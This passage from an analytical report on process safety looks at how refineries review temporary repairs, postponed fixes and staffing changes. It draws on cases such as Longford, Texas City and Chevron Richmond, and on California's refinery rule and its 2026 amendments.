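On the morning of 18 February, steam was escaping from a flange that workers had opened to isolate the expander. The steam showed that the slide valve was leaking. A manager wrote in his notes, "Does the leaking spent slide valve invalidate the Variance?" The work continued, and the control room cut the steam flow so that workers could reach the flange. The flow was still nearly four times the minimum in the Variance, but it could no longer hold back the oil vapour. At 8:48 am the vapour exploded in the dust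 filter. Four contractors were hurt running away and needed first aid, and a large piece of debris landed within a few feet of tanks containing highly toxic hydrofluoric acid.

The success in 2012 was weaker evidence than it seemed. CSB could not determine from the plant data whether the steam had kept the reactor pressure above the column pressure that time, and the catalyst alone may have prevented an explosion. People were reluctant to question the steam figure because it was in an approved document. An operator told CSB that when he asked whether the flow should be much higher, his supervisor replied that the engineers had looked at it.

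An expiry date would probably not have been enough here, because five managers gave a new approval without the fresh review that should have come before it. The CSB recommended that a team including an experienced operator meet to examine each Variance, and that the decision go to a higher level of management if the team cannot agree. It also advised firms to check that the original conditions and assumptions still hold before reusing a saved deviation. The Variance did not cover opening the flange, for which the refinery relied on valves that its own rules did not accept for isolation.

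### Temporary repairs and postponed fixes in California

California's refinery rule, which took effect in October 2017, is more explicit than OSHA's about temporary repairs. Under the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, a refinery's change procedure must include provisions for temporary repairs, "including temporary pipe repairs". The rule's definition of a temporary pipe repair covers active and potential leaks, and extends to steam or water pipes whose failure could lead to a major incident. A refinery therefore cannot easily treat installing a clamp as routine maintenance. But the rule sets no maximum life for one, so the refinery still chooses how long the clamp stays in place.

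Clamps can stay in service for a long time. OSHA found one refinery still using a leaking elbow in a pipe carrying waste hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas, after a clamp had failed to fix the fault. At the Torrance refinery, a clamped pipe leaked hydrofluoric acid in September 2015, seven months after the explosion there.

The California rule also controls the postponement of safety fixes. When a hazard analysis, accident investigation or audit leads to a corrective action, the refinery must give it a completion date and a responsible person. It must then carry out a change review before altering that date. The general limits are:

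- 30 months for work that does not need a shutdown;
- 18 months for actions from audits and accident investigations;
- the next scheduled major maintenance shutdown for work that needs one.

A refinery that cannot meet a deadline must provide adequate interim safeguards, record its reasons and the change review, and set a new timetable that affected employees can see. These requirements make sense because a delay changes the plant's risk even though the equipment stays the same. They also make someone justify a delay that might otherwise happen through neglect, as happened with the procedure Equilon never finished.

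However, the clause applies to actions that arise from the listed studies, so it might not cover an overdue inspection like the one at Torrance. CSB's recommendation to ExxonMobil is broader and calls for a risk evaluation whenever safety-critical equipment runs past its inspection or maintenance interval. Under the federal standard, OSHA similarly criticised a refinery for delaying the replacement of six wrongly sized relief systems without a change review, and it lists changes to pipe inspection intervals among those that need one.

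California's workplace safety regulator agreed in a 2024 settlement to propose amendments to the rule. The settlement resolved two lawsuits that the refiners' association filed in 2019. The list in a 2026 bill analysis by the California Legislature does not include temporary repairs or completion dates.

### Signs a reviewer can count

Marsh recommends monthly counts of temporary and emergency changes, with the names of the owners of overdue changes. The number of expired temporary changes still in place is the most direct sign of trouble. How long they are overdue also matters, because one change that is three years late may be more worrying than ten that are each a day late.

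A site can avoid having any overdue temporary changes by extending each one the day before it expires, so a reviewer should also count repeated extensions. If a change is on its third extension, the reviewer can ask what the latest review examined. Identical wording on all three extension forms suggests that nobody looked at the equipment again.

For emergency approvals, the useful figure is their share of all approvals:

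*emergency share = emergency approvals / all approvals*

If emergency changes rise from 6% of a site's approved changes one year to 20% the next, staff may be using the emergency route to avoid the normal one, although a severe storm could also cause the rise. A sample of the forms should show whether the problems were sudden or had been known for weeks. A very low share can also be a bad sign, since a plant that runs day and night but reports no emergency changes may be making them without approval. The reviewer can check for this in the night shift's logbook.

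All three counts omit changes that nobody registered, such as the tubing in the *Beacon* case. To find those changes, a reviewer has to do a walk-down and check every clamp, hose and improvised connection against the register.

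## Changes to staffing and organisation

A plant can become more dangerous when its staffing changes, even if every pipe and valve stays the same. Operators protect a plant by noticing that a level or temperature is wrong and correcting it before an automatic trip has to stop the process. Kletz (2003), in *The Management of Organisational Change*, points out that designers decide how reliable a trip must be on the assumption that operators will catch most deviations first. Suppose a dangerous deviation begins once a year, operators miss 1 in 10, and the trip fails 1 time in 100. The expected accident rate is

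*1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year*

or one in 1,000 years. If a smaller or more tired crew misses 3 in 10, the rate triples to about one in 330 years with exactly the same equipment.

An organisational change is a change to staffing, shifts, responsibilities or reporting lines that can affect process safety. Merging two jobs is a common example. The firm asks the person who is leaving to list their duties, but Kletz warns that the list tends to omit duties done by custom. A departing fitter, for example, may have been the only one who understood a particular machine. Someone who takes on another specialist's work may not know when to ask for help. This happened at Flixborough, where the men who built the bypass never called the engineer who was available to help.

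Changes to shifts can do harm even when they last only a few days. Kletz describes an ethylene plant where everyone normally worked 12-hour shifts during a start-up so that more people were present. During one start-up, the operators refused and kept to eight-hour shifts, while their foremen and managers worked 12. The two groups changed over at different times, which broke up teams that had worked together for years. At 2 am the crew began feeding cold liquid into a column whose level indicator was disconnected. They did not notice the missing reading until 7 am, and nobody looked closely at the column until noon. By then the liquid was overflowing into the flare stack, which failed because of the cold, and a fire followed.

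Kletz also blames job cuts made about seven years earlier, which removed a layer of management, including a post whose holder would probably have called off the start-up. This is his own judgement, but it shows how long an organisational change can take to cause trouble.

### Why these changes escape review

A change procedure built around equipment usually begins with a work order, a purchase or a software edit. A staffing cut produces none of these. Head office may decide it for the whole company, and the personnel and finance staff who carry it out may never have seen a change form. Sometimes staffing falls without any decision because a vacancy stays open.

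The test for replacement in kind does not help much with staffing changes, because a job title does not adequately specify a person's knowledge and experience. Two operators may hold the same qualification even though one has 20 years' experience of the unit and the other has six months. They may perform equally well in steady running, so managers may not notice the loss of experience when one replaces the other.

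The industry was slow to recognise the risks of organisational change. It had guidance by 1998, when the Chemical Manufacturers Association published *Management of Safety and Health During Organizational Change*, a toolkit that Contra Costa County in California still reproduced in 2024. Kletz cites a 2002 survey in which nearly half of the American companies that replied said their change procedures included organisational change. He cautions that these procedures may not have covered every kind of organisational change.

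### The engineers who left Longford

Esso's gas plant at Longford in Victoria, Australia, exploded on 25 September 1998, killing two employees and injuring eight. A Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, reported on the explosion in 1999. The Victorian Coroner's *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery* later drew on the Commission's findings.

The plant circulated warm oil to heat several vessels. On the morning of the accident the oil pumps stopped and the staff could not restart them. One heat exchanger, which normally ran at about 100°C, cooled to about −48°C, cold enough to make its steel brittle. Workers saw ice on it but were concentrating on a leak in the vessel next to it. Shortly after noon they got hot oil flowing again. The sudden heat stressed the cold steel, and the exchanger cracked open at about 12.25 pm.

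Neither the operators nor their supervisors knew that losing the oil flow was dangerous. The Commission attributed this directly to poor training, and found that the plant had no current procedure for the situation. It also examined two reorganisations. According to Clarke (2000), in *Longford Royal Commission into the Explosion and Fire on 25 September 1998*, the first was in 1992, when Esso moved the plant's engineers to Melbourne, about two hours' drive away. In the second, between 1993 and 1997, Esso gave operators more responsibility and reduced the number of supervisors, leaving one for each 12-hour shift.

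The engineers had monitored whether the plant was running within its safe operating limits. The Commission found that moving them to Melbourne "deprived operations personnel of engineering expertise and knowledge" that they had gained from everyday contact. Staff could still telephone the engineers, but an operator who would admit ignorance while chatting in the control room might not make a formal call to head office. Operators also had to recognise that they needed an engineer. On the day of the leak, the senior person on site telephoned the absent plant manager, who told him to ring the production manager in Melbourne. The production manager was not there, so he left a message.

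The same production manager told the Commission that the relocation was irrelevant, because engineers could see the plant's data remotely and the plant manager was himself an engineer. The first point is weak because, by the Victorian Coroner's account, the system that sent data off site recorded only about 30% of the unit's instruments. The second is awkward for Esso, since Kletz reports that the plant manager did not know about the danger either. But his not knowing also makes it less certain that engineers on site would have prevented the explosion.

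The evidence about the supervisors' reduced role is weaker still. The Commission had difficulty linking this change to the accident, though it thought that reviewing the change beforehand might have revealed the gaps in operators' knowledge. A HAZOP of the unit, which Esso had planned but kept postponing, would have been a more direct way to find the hazard.

Esso should have assessed both reorganisations under its own change procedure. The socialist news site WSWS (1999) quotes the Commission's finding that the engineers' move "qualified as a permanent change to operating practices" and needed a risk assessment under Esso's rules. Esso did not do one. Its broad written definition of change was not enough, because nobody applied it to a decision that was part of a company-wide restructuring.

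### Staffing and fatigue at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit after a long maintenance shutdown. They pumped liquid into a distillation tower for more than three hours while the valve that should have drained it was closed. The tower overfilled, flammable liquid escaped through a vent stack, and the vapour exploded. The accident killed 15 people and injured 180.

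The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) found that a staffing assessment had recommended an extra control room operator for every start-up of this unit, but BP had not assigned one. The refinery had also cut its central training department from 28 people to eight. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* (2007), the operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. That comes to

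*12 × 29 = 348 hours*

compared with about 166 hours over the same period in a 40-hour week. CSB concluded that fatigue contributed to the error with the valve. It also found many technical and organisational faults, so better staffing would have addressed only part of the problem.

The CSB recommended that OSHA amend its standard to require a change review for organisational changes that might affect process safety, including reorganisations, changes in staffing levels or experience, and budget cuts. It also found that no federal rule or industry guideline limited fatigue, and asked the American Petroleum Institute to develop a standard. A fatigue standard complements change reviews, which assess whether new arrangements are safe, because it can limit working hours under arrangements that nobody regards as new.

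### What OSHA's 2009 memo covers

OSHA did not amend the standard. Instead, Fairfax sent its regional administrators a memo on 31 March 2009 about how the existing clause applied. His examples closely match CSB's list, but he stated that the memo did not add to the types of change that need review.

His test has two steps. An organisational change needs a review if it leads to, or could reasonably be expected to lead to, a change in a covered plant's chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures or facilities. He gives two examples:

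- A firm reduces the number of people running a process, and those who remain can no longer follow the existing operating procedures. It must review the change and may have to rewrite the procedures, for emergencies as well as normal production.
- A firm cuts its maintenance budget so deeply that it has to test or inspect equipment less often. This alters its maintenance procedures, so it needs a review.

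The clause does not cover changes among corporate or administrative staff whose duties are unrelated to operations or maintenance. Inspectors should consider a citation when a firm changes one of the five listed items without a written change procedure, even if a reorganisation caused the change. They should also consider one when a review has identified a hazard and the firm is slow to control it.

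This test can miss changes whose link to a procedure or a piece of equipment is hard to see. At Longford, moving the engineers did not alter any equipment or written instructions, so a firm could argue that the clause did not apply. The memo mentions changes in "staff experience", which suggests that OSHA would want a review when novices replace veterans. But if the novices use the same equipment and procedures, it is unclear which of the five things has changed, and a firm could contest a citation on that point.

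### California's subsection (t)

California's refinery rule requires a separate procedure for organisational changes. Under subsection (t), in the text published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, a refinery must appoint a team to assess a change before it does any of the following:

- reduces staffing levels;
- reduces the classification levels of employees, for example by filling a senior operator's post with a junior one;
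- changes the length of shifts;
- increases employees' responsibilities by 15% or more.

The assessment is required if the change will last more than 90 calendar days and affect operations, engineering, maintenance, health and safety, or emergency response. The requirement also applies to refineries that use contractors' employees in permanent positions.

The refinery must first make sure the job descriptions of everyone potentially affected are current and accurate. This partly deals with Kletz's problem of forgotten duties, but only if the people doing the jobs help write the descriptions. Employees and their representatives must be able to take part throughout the assessment, and a recognised union may choose which employees join the team. The written assessment must describe the change, the make-up of the team, the factors the team considered, and its findings and recommendations.

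The assessment must also include a human factors analysis, which examines how well the work suits the people doing it. The analysis covers staffing levels, task complexity and duration, training and experience, fatigue and overtime, communication, control equipment, physical conditions, and the clarity of procedures. The refinery manager or a delegate then certifies, after "reasonable inquiry", that the assessment is accurate and that the change meets the subsection's requirements. The refinery must tell affected employees before it makes the change.

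The manager's certificate is a limited safeguard. Subsection (t) sets no minimum crew and does not forbid a change that the team considers unsafe. For hazard analyses and several other studies, the rule lets a refinery reject a team's recommendation only on specified written grounds, and cost alone is not enough. Organisational change assessments are not listed among those studies. It therefore seems that a manager could truthfully certify an assessment that advised against a staffing cut and then make the cut anyway. The state can demand to see the document, but the refinery does not have to wait for the state's approval.

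The triggers would have covered some of the earlier changes but not others. Reducing the number of supervisors at Longford would clearly have needed an assessment. Moving the engineers might not have, since Esso could have said it still employed the same number in the same grades. At Texas City, 29 long days in a row would have fallen well short of 90, and the rule covers shift length but not the number of consecutive shifts. But subsection (t) requires procedures for organisational changes in general, so a refinery could choose to assess these cases too.

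The rule has so far stayed in place despite pressure to relax it. *Steelworkers, Bluegreen Alliance beat oil giant 'safety' plans* (Gruenberg, 2026) reports that California's standards board rejected refiners' proposals for looser rules. *After refinery explosions, California lawmakers move to preserve safety rules* (CalMatters, 2026) describes a bill, advancing in August 2026, that would write the existing worker protections into state law.

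### Cutting a crew from six to five

Suppose a refinery unit has six operators on each shift, one at the control board and five outside, and managers want to remove one outside job permanently. The cut reduces staffing for more than 90 days, so the refinery needs an assessment. If the six shared the work equally, each of the remaining five takes on

*6/5 − 1 = 0.20*

or 20% more, which passes the 15% threshold as well. That matters because the wording is slightly ambiguous. The 15% most naturally applies only to responsibilities, but a refinery might argue that it applies to staffing cuts too. Losing one operator in six is a cut of 16.7%, so this change needs an assessment on either reading. Losing one in eight is a cut of 12.5%, and the refinery might then try to avoid one.

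The threshold is harder to apply when the number of operators stays the same, because subsection (t) does not define how to measure responsibility. If an operator with 40 listed duties receives five more, the number of duties rises by 12.5%. But if the original duties took eight hours of a shift and the new ones take an hour and a half, the time required rises by almost 19%. The refinery could justify skipping the assessment by counting duties instead of hours.

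Neither figure is much help in judging how the crew would cope with an emergency. Suppose that after a power failure the crew has 15 minutes to close five valves by hand. The valves are far apart, and each takes one person 10 minutes. Five outside operators can close them all in 10 minutes. With four, somebody has to close two, and the last valve closes after 20 minutes, which is too late. The response time has doubled, although the average workload has risen by only a fifth. A full crew of six would have the same problem whenever one outside operator was off sick, so the team should also check how often shifts already run short.

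The team might recommend a valve that the control room can close remotely. Fitting it would be an equipment change with its own review, and the refinery would need to complete that change before cutting the job. The team should also try the procedure on the plant with five people, preferably at night, since written estimates of task times can be too low.

Managers could avoid the compulsory assessment by calling the removal of one crew member a 90-day trial, because the assessment is required only for changes lasting more than 90 days. The crew would still be one person short from the first shift. Subsection (t) also does not specify whether several consecutive short trials count as one change.

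### Replacement workers at Martinez

A labour dispute in 2026 raised the question of what happens when a plant replaces most of its workforce at once. Marathon Petroleum's Martinez Renewables plant, near San Francisco, makes renewable diesel. In November 2023, a furnace tube burst there during a start-up, and the fire severely burned a worker. KQED's *Marathon's Martinez Refinery Hit With State Fines Over Fire That Burned Worker* reports that the state issued $188,000 in penalties over the accident.

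More than 100 steelworkers went on strike at the plant in late April 2026 after nearly four months of contract talks, according to KQED's *Martinez Renewable Refinery Workers Strike Amid Contract Dispute, Demand Safer Conditions*. They complained of understaffing and excessive overtime. By late July, Marathon had locked them out and others were doing their jobs, according to Biofuels Digest's *Marathon renewable refinery workers cite safety concerns during labor dispute* (2026).

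The state then fined Marathon after finding that the company had not properly trained all of the replacement workers and had exposed them to potentially deadly hazards, according to Gross (2026) in *California Refinery That Locked Out Workers Fined for Safety Violations*. This fine is separate from the penalties for the 2023 fire.

The state has applied its older, less demanding rule to plants that process renewable feedstock, but even subsection (t) of the newer rule might not have given protection here. If Marathon had filled every post with someone of the same grade on the same shift pattern, it might not have met any of the four triggers. The human factors analysis includes experience, but a loss of experience does not by itself require a refinery to do the analysis.

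Training requirements are easier to enforce. Both the federal standard and California's refinery rule require a record of each operator's training and of how the employer checked that the operator understood it. During a lockout, an inspector can ask for each replacement worker's records, but it is much harder to establish what the locked-out workers knew about the plant and had never written down.

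## Major refinery changes in California after the Chevron Richmond fire

On 6 August 2012 a pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, releasing gas-oil, a combustible liquid distilled from crude oil. The gas-oil formed a vapour cloud that caught fire. Nineteen workers narrowly escaped, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB draft report says neglect led to Chevron Richmond refinery fire*. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Board Approves Chevron Refinery Final Report with a Unanimous Vote* (2015) reports that more than 15,000 residents sought medical attention.

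The fire led California to write its refinery rule, which requires extra analyses before a refinery makes a major change. The refinery itself still approves the change. Since 2019 the oil industry has tried to narrow the meaning of "major", and in 2026 it partly succeeded.

### A pipe nobody replaced

The eight-inch pipe that ruptured dated from 1976. *CSB releases technical report on Chevron 2012 pipe rupture and fire*, a summary of the laboratory findings in the trade magazine ISHN, reports that the pipe failed because of severe sulfidation corrosion. In this process, sulphur compounds in hot oil react with the iron in steel and gradually thin the pipe wall. Silicon slows the reaction, but the samples from Richmond contained very little of it. Carbon steel pipes that look identical can thin at very different rates depending on their silicon content.

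The rate matters a great deal over decades. Suppose, for illustration, that a pipe wall has 6 mm of metal to spare. At 0.1 mm a year, that lasts

*6 / 0.1 = 60 years*

At 0.2 mm a year it lasts only 30, and a pipe installed in 1976 would have reached its limit in 2006.

The sulfur content of Richmond's crude oil had risen over the years, which tends to speed up sulfidation corrosion. The sulfur content stayed within the unit's design range, so the refinery could argue that the change needed no management of change review. A gradual change also has no obvious date at which to start a review.

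The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) mainly criticized Chevron for what it had left unchanged. The CSB's chairman said that the company had failed to replace critical sections of piping over ten years. *CSB Draft Interim Report on 2012 Chevron Fire* (2013) blames missed opportunities to use a safer design and a failure to identify and evaluate damage mechanisms, the processes by which equipment deteriorates. The campaign group California Environmental Voters later cited the CSB's investigation as showing that managers had ignored repeated warnings from employees.

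Change review does little about this kind of neglect because it begins only when somebody proposes a change. It may even slightly discourage the best remedy, a more resistant alloy, because switching to one would have required a review. Replacing the pipe with the same steel would have been exempt as a replacement in kind.

### What counts as a major change

After the fire, a working group set up by the governor recommended stronger refinery rules. The CSB also called for substantial changes (Inspectioneering, 2014). Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety regulator, drafted a new rule, and the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board approved it in May 2017. In Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Workplace safety and health regulation approved for refineries*, the head of the department responsible calls the rule the most protective in the nation.

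The rule is section 5189.1 of Title 8 of the state's regulations. Like the federal standard, it requires a review of every change except a replacement in kind. It then singles out major changes, which the text published by the California Department of Industrial Relations defines as any of the following:

- a new process, new process equipment or a new highly hazardous material;
- any operational change outside established safe operating limits;
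- any alteration that introduces a new process safety hazard or worsens an existing one.

A process safety hazard is one that could cause a major incident, death or serious physical harm.

The first trigger is the easiest to apply, because a reviewer can usually tell that equipment is new without understanding why it might be dangerous. The second requires comparing the change with written limits, and the third depends on someone noticing the hazard.

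### Two analyses before the change

If a process is subject to a damage mechanism, the refinery must revisit its damage mechanism review before approving a major change. If the change may introduce a damage mechanism, the refinery must carry out a new review. A team with expertise in engineering, inspection, material damage and operations looks for corrosion, cracking, erosion and other damage. The team checks whether the materials suit their use and whether operating conditions could speed up the damage. It must also consider the inspection history and the experience of other refineries.

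The refinery must also complete a hierarchy of hazard controls analysis before making the change. The team, which must include an operator who currently works on the process, looks for ways to remove or control each hazard and ranks them from most to least effective. Consider again the valve that lets workers shut off a vessel for cleaning but also cuts it off from its only relief valve. A team might list these options:

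1. *First-order inherent safety* eliminates the hazard. The plant could filter out the deposits, so that nobody needs to shut off the vessel, and leave out the valve.
2. *Second-order inherent safety* makes the hazard less severe or less likely without add-on devices. The plant could heat the vessel with a cooler fluid, which could not raise the pressure as far.
3. *Passive safeguards* work without any device having to operate. The plant could install a vessel strong enough for the highest pressure the trapped liquid could reach.
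4. *Active safeguards* respond to a problem. The vessel could have its own relief valve.
5. *Procedural safeguards* depend on people. Staff could lock the new valve open and follow written instructions for closing it.

At Geismar, the 2006 hazard analysis team recommended that Williams consider locking a valve open on each reboiler, a measure from the bottom of this list. A team following California's rule has to start at the top and recommend eliminating hazards "to the greatest extent feasible" before relying on weaker measures. The team must therefore consider whether the plant needs the valve at all, but the ranking does not help if the team overlooks the blocked relief path.

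The rule is less strict about when safeguards must be in place than about when the analysis must be done. A refinery must implement or resolve the recommendations before starting up a new process. For a modified process, it must include the recommendations in the change file, but the rule does not clearly require it to carry them out before start-up. The rule's 30-month limit for work that does not need a shutdown would then apply. A refinery could therefore apparently start using the new valve with a lock on it as an interim safeguard and fit the relief valve later.

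### Refusing a recommendation

A refinery can reject a recommendation from either analysis only if it can show in writing that:

- the analysis contains material factual errors;
- the recommendation is not relevant to process safety; or
- the recommendation is infeasible, for reasons that do not rest solely on cost.

It may also substitute another measure that is at least as protective. In either case, it must invite comments from the team and record them along with its final decision.

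The rule's clause on cost is useful but leaves some room for evasion. The rule defines "feasible" in terms of economic, technical, legal and social factors. Managers cannot refuse a relief valve solely because they think it is too expensive, but they could add that it would be difficult to install in the available space. Nobody outside the refinery has to accept this explanation before the change goes ahead.

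The limits on refusing recommendations apply to several named studies, including the two compulsory analyses, but not to ordinary change reviews. If reviewers of a minor change recommend a relief valve, managers can apparently decline without proving any of the three grounds. Whether a change is classified as major therefore determines both how much analysis managers must do and how freely they can overrule their reviewers.

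### Who sees the analysis

The refinery must give Cal/OSHA, on request, any document it produces under the rule. It does not need the agency's approval for a major change, and it does not have to wait for an inspector to read the file. The rule makes the refinery manager responsible for compliance. An inspector who requests an analysis and finds it weak can criticise it, but the altered plant may already be running by then.

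Residents have found it harder to see these documents. The Torrance Refinery Action Alliance wanted the hazard controls analyses for two refineries that use hydrofluoric acid, because the analyses should discuss safer alternatives. Its representative, Steven Goldsmith, told a state hearing in 2025 that the Los Angeles fire department had never received one of the two. The group obtained the other through a public records request, but the answer to every question was blacked out.

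The California Environmental Protection Agency (CalEPA) reproduces his account in its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), among the comments on its parallel refinery rule, which local agencies enforce. The rule requires publication of the analyses for new processes, units and facilities, but most of California's refineries are decades old. CalEPA replied that the complaint was outside the scope of its proposal.

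### Workers' part in a change review

Section 5189.1 gives workers a much larger role than the federal standard does. The refinery must have a written plan for their "effective participation" throughout change reviews and the two required analyses. A union can choose which employees take part. Employees and their representatives can see all the documents, including trade secrets if they agree to keep them confidential.

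Workers can also refuse a task that could reasonably cause death or serious harm, and the qualified operator in charge of a unit can shut it down. Workers can report hazards anonymously, and the refinery must answer written reports within 30 days. These rights don't let workers veto a change. An operator who argues against the new valve in the review and is overruled can still shut the unit down later if the valve creates a hazard.

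Early enforcement of these rights had mixed results. Contra Costa Health, the county department that audits refineries around Richmond and Martinez, told CalEPA that some meeting invitations arrived as little as five minutes beforehand. One refinery emailed a single union representative, who was off work that day, about a meeting the same day. The department also knew of refineries that had delayed a meeting about a change until opponents of the change were off shift.

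These examples do not show how common the practice was, but they come from an agency that inspects the sites. The practice is hard to detect from the paperwork. The file for a change might show that the refinery invited the union and nobody came, and an auditor would have to compare the invitation with the shift roster to find out why.

### The lawsuits and the settlement

The Western States Petroleum Association (WSPA), which represents the refiners, filed two lawsuits on 9 July 2019. It argued in state court that the rule conflicted with the statutes that authorized it and was neither necessary nor clear. It argued in federal court that the rule's worker participation provisions interfered with collective bargaining, which federal law governs.

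The state settled, and both cases ended in September 2024. The United Steelworkers had joined the litigation to defend the rule but refused to sign the settlement, complaining that the two sides had negotiated it without workers or residents. The settlement required the state to propose amendments but not to adopt them.

CalEPA published its proposal in March 2025, and the standards board published one for section 5189.1 that November. Under the board's proposal, set out in the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Proposed Text*, a new process would always be a major change. New equipment, a new hazardous material or any other alteration would be major only if it resulted in "any operational change outside of established safe operating limits". Introducing a new hazard or worsening an existing one would no longer make a change major by itself.

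The proposal also affected the analyses and the people who take part in them:

- The hazard controls team would choose the measures that it judged most effective against all the hazards together. It would also have to explain why it had not recommended other measures it had analysed.
- A refinery would provide for effective participation by giving advance notice and considering what participants said. It would not have to delay a meeting if the representative failed to attend.
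- An employee representative would have to be an on-site employee who was qualified for the task.
- Small quantities of hazardous materials would no longer count as highly hazardous. The general thresholds are 55 gallons of a liquid, 500 pounds of a solid or 200 cubic feet of a gas, with lower ones for some substances.

Removing one hazard can make another worse, as the Western States Petroleum Association (WSPA) pointed out, so a team needs to consider hazards together. If the team explained why it rejected an option, a weak analysis would also be easier to spot.

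The change to employee representatives is harder to defend. The state reasoned that on-site employees know best how the plant runs day to day. But Norman Rogers of the Steelworkers objected that the change would exclude retirees with more than 35 years' experience, who may have written the procedures under review. At the Louisville factory, the staff who knew the reason for the larger relief valves had left, and a retiree might have been the only person who could explain it.

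### One valve under two definitions

Under the 2017 definition of a major change, installing a valve that can isolate a vessel counts as one because the valve is new process equipment. The refinery must therefore carry out the hazard controls analysis even if nobody has noticed that the valve can block the relief path.

Under the proposed definition, a reviewer would ask whether the valve takes operation outside safe limits. The vessel's pressure limit is unchanged, and normal operation should stay well below it whether the valve is open or closed. Pressure exceeds the limit only if somebody heats the isolated vessel while it contains liquid, which would be an accident rather than planned operation. On a natural reading, the valve is therefore not a major change.

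The two definitions also differ on other cases:

| Change | 2017 definition | Proposed definition |
|---|---|---|
| A new processing unit | Major | Major |
| A valve that can isolate a vessel from its relief valve | Major, as new equipment | Not major if the limits stay the same |
| Running a reactor above its temperature limit | Major | Major |
| Storing a new highly hazardous material | Major | Not major if operation stays within limits |
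| A more sulphurous crude, within its limits | Major only if somebody sees that it worsens a hazard | Not major |

The third trigger in the 2017 rule would not have been enough at Geismar, because Williams' reviewers did not see that the valves worsened a hazard. The trigger for new equipment would have covered the valves even though the reviewers missed this, so it is the more serious loss in the proposal.

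CalEPA denied that refineries could skip the analysis under the new wording, saying they would still need one before installing equipment that "could impact safe operation". That test would cover the valve, but a refinery that wanted to avoid the analysis would rely on the definition, which is narrower because it requires the equipment to result in operation outside the limits.

For crude oil like Richmond's, the damage mechanism review probably matters more than either definition of a major change. Every process with a damage mechanism needs a review, and the refinery must revalidate it at least every five years even if nobody has reported a change. The new definition would not change that schedule, so a refinery could still process a more corrosive crude for several years between reviews.

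### The case for and against the narrower definition

WSPA's main complaint was that the 2017 wording is too subjective. A refinery and an inspector could disagree about whether an alteration "worsens" a hazard, and the refinery might not learn it had broken the rule until it received a citation. It is easier to check whether operation stays within written limits. WSPA added that every other change would still get an ordinary review, so specialists could study the changes that matter most.

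This argument has some merit, because treating every new fitting as major would use up a team's time and attention. But the CSB pointed out that CalEPA's proposal gave no examples of the definition being too broad, and it thought guidance and training could deal with inconsistent use. Contra Costa Health also described a fairly objective way to apply the old test. Its auditors compared a change with the refinery's hazard analysis and counted it as major if it created a new accident scenario or raised the risk ranking of an existing one.

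The limits are less objective than they seem, because the refinery sets them. Contra Costa Health warned that a plant with few documented limits might count few changes as major, since it would have little to compare them with. CalEPA replied that refineries must already document their limits. That is true, but limits on pressure and temperature do little to show whether a relief path is open. Robert Travis, a Steelworkers member at Chevron Richmond, said new equipment can be far more dangerous than the old without affecting any operating limit.

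Contra Costa Health thought the definition, though narrower overall, might extend to temporary clamps and the bypassing of alarms or interlocks, which many refineries handle with a short form and a 72-hour limit. If so, refineries would spend more time analysing brief departures from their limits and less on permanent new equipment.

Kern County's health department suggested a compromise that would have kept the hazard test but let a refinery document a risk ranking to show that a small change did not need the full analysis. This seems better than either definition because it would spare trivial changes the full analysis while leaving inspectors a written judgement to challenge. A refinery could still rank a change wrongly, so new equipment connected to a relief system should probably get the full analysis whatever its ranking. CalEPA rejected the proposal, saying its own wording was "more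 quantifiable and enforceable".

The state's account of its motives is not entirely convincing. In the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Initial Statement of Reasons*, the standards board says the amendments "only clarify" existing requirements and estimates their total cost to 11 refineries at $21,260.80. WSPA, however, supported the new definition partly because it would spare minor changes from "much more onerous" reviews. The two descriptions cannot both be right, and WSPA's fits the text better.

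The board's stronger reason was the legal risk of leaving section 5189.1 alone. The lawsuits might resume, a court might strike down the rule, and cited refineries could use the same arguments in their defence. A weaker rule could protect workers better than a strong one that a court strikes down. But this supports compromise in general, and does not show that this particular definition is safe.

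### What California adopted in 2026

The two proposals had different outcomes. The California Office of Administrative Law approved CalEPA's amendments on 10 April, to take effect on 1 July (*Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action*, 2026). Despite strong objections from the CSB, unions, local agencies and residents, CalEPA made only one substantial change to its proposed definition of "major". It restored the old wording for other chemical plants, because its first draft had accidentally narrowed the definition for them too.

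As a result, CalEPA's definition of a major change is now narrower for refineries than for less strictly regulated plants. An alteration that adds a hazard within the operating limits is still major at a chemical plant but not at a refinery. The comparison is a little unfair, since only refineries must do a hazard controls analysis. But the state added the refinery programme in 2017 because refineries needed stricter rules after the Richmond fire, and the CSB objected that the amendment contradicts that purpose.

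CalEPA also refused to set a minimum notice period for meetings. Contra Costa Health had asked for 72 hours, with an exception for emergency changes. CalEPA replied that circumstances vary and that each refinery should settle the matter in its participation plan. A plan could set a sensible period, but the amendment itself does not rule out inviting people five minutes before a meeting.

The standards board held a hearing on its own proposal on 15 January 2026. As Gruenberg reported, it rejected the refiners' proposals for looser rules. In July the California Department of Industrial Relations listed no effective date for any amendment, and in August section 5189.1 still had the 2017 definition.

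Refineries must comply with both rules, so a refinery that installs the isolating valve must still carry out the full analysis under section 5189.1. Cal/OSHA can cite the refinery for skipping the analysis, but a local agency enforcing CalEPA's rule may no longer be able to. WSPA had complained that the two rules defined "major change" differently, and the difference is now greater. The state still faces the risk of renewed litigation that the settlement was meant to remove.

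### Refineries that switched to biofuel

Section 5189.1 applies only to sites in the federal industry category for petroleum refineries. When the Martinez refinery switched from crude oil to renewable feedstock, the state applied its older process safety rule instead. That rule closely follows the federal standard and does not require either of the extra analyses that Section 5189.1 requires for a major change. The switch changed the plant's equipment and also moved the site to a weaker system for reviewing later changes.

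Renewable diesel plants still handle flammable liquids and gases in furnaces and pressure vessels, so the difference in wording does not reflect a clear difference in danger. Jerome Serrano, a Steelworkers member injured at Martinez in November 2023, told a CalEPA hearing that he was working on a start-up project there at a time when the refinery rule did not mention renewable fuels.

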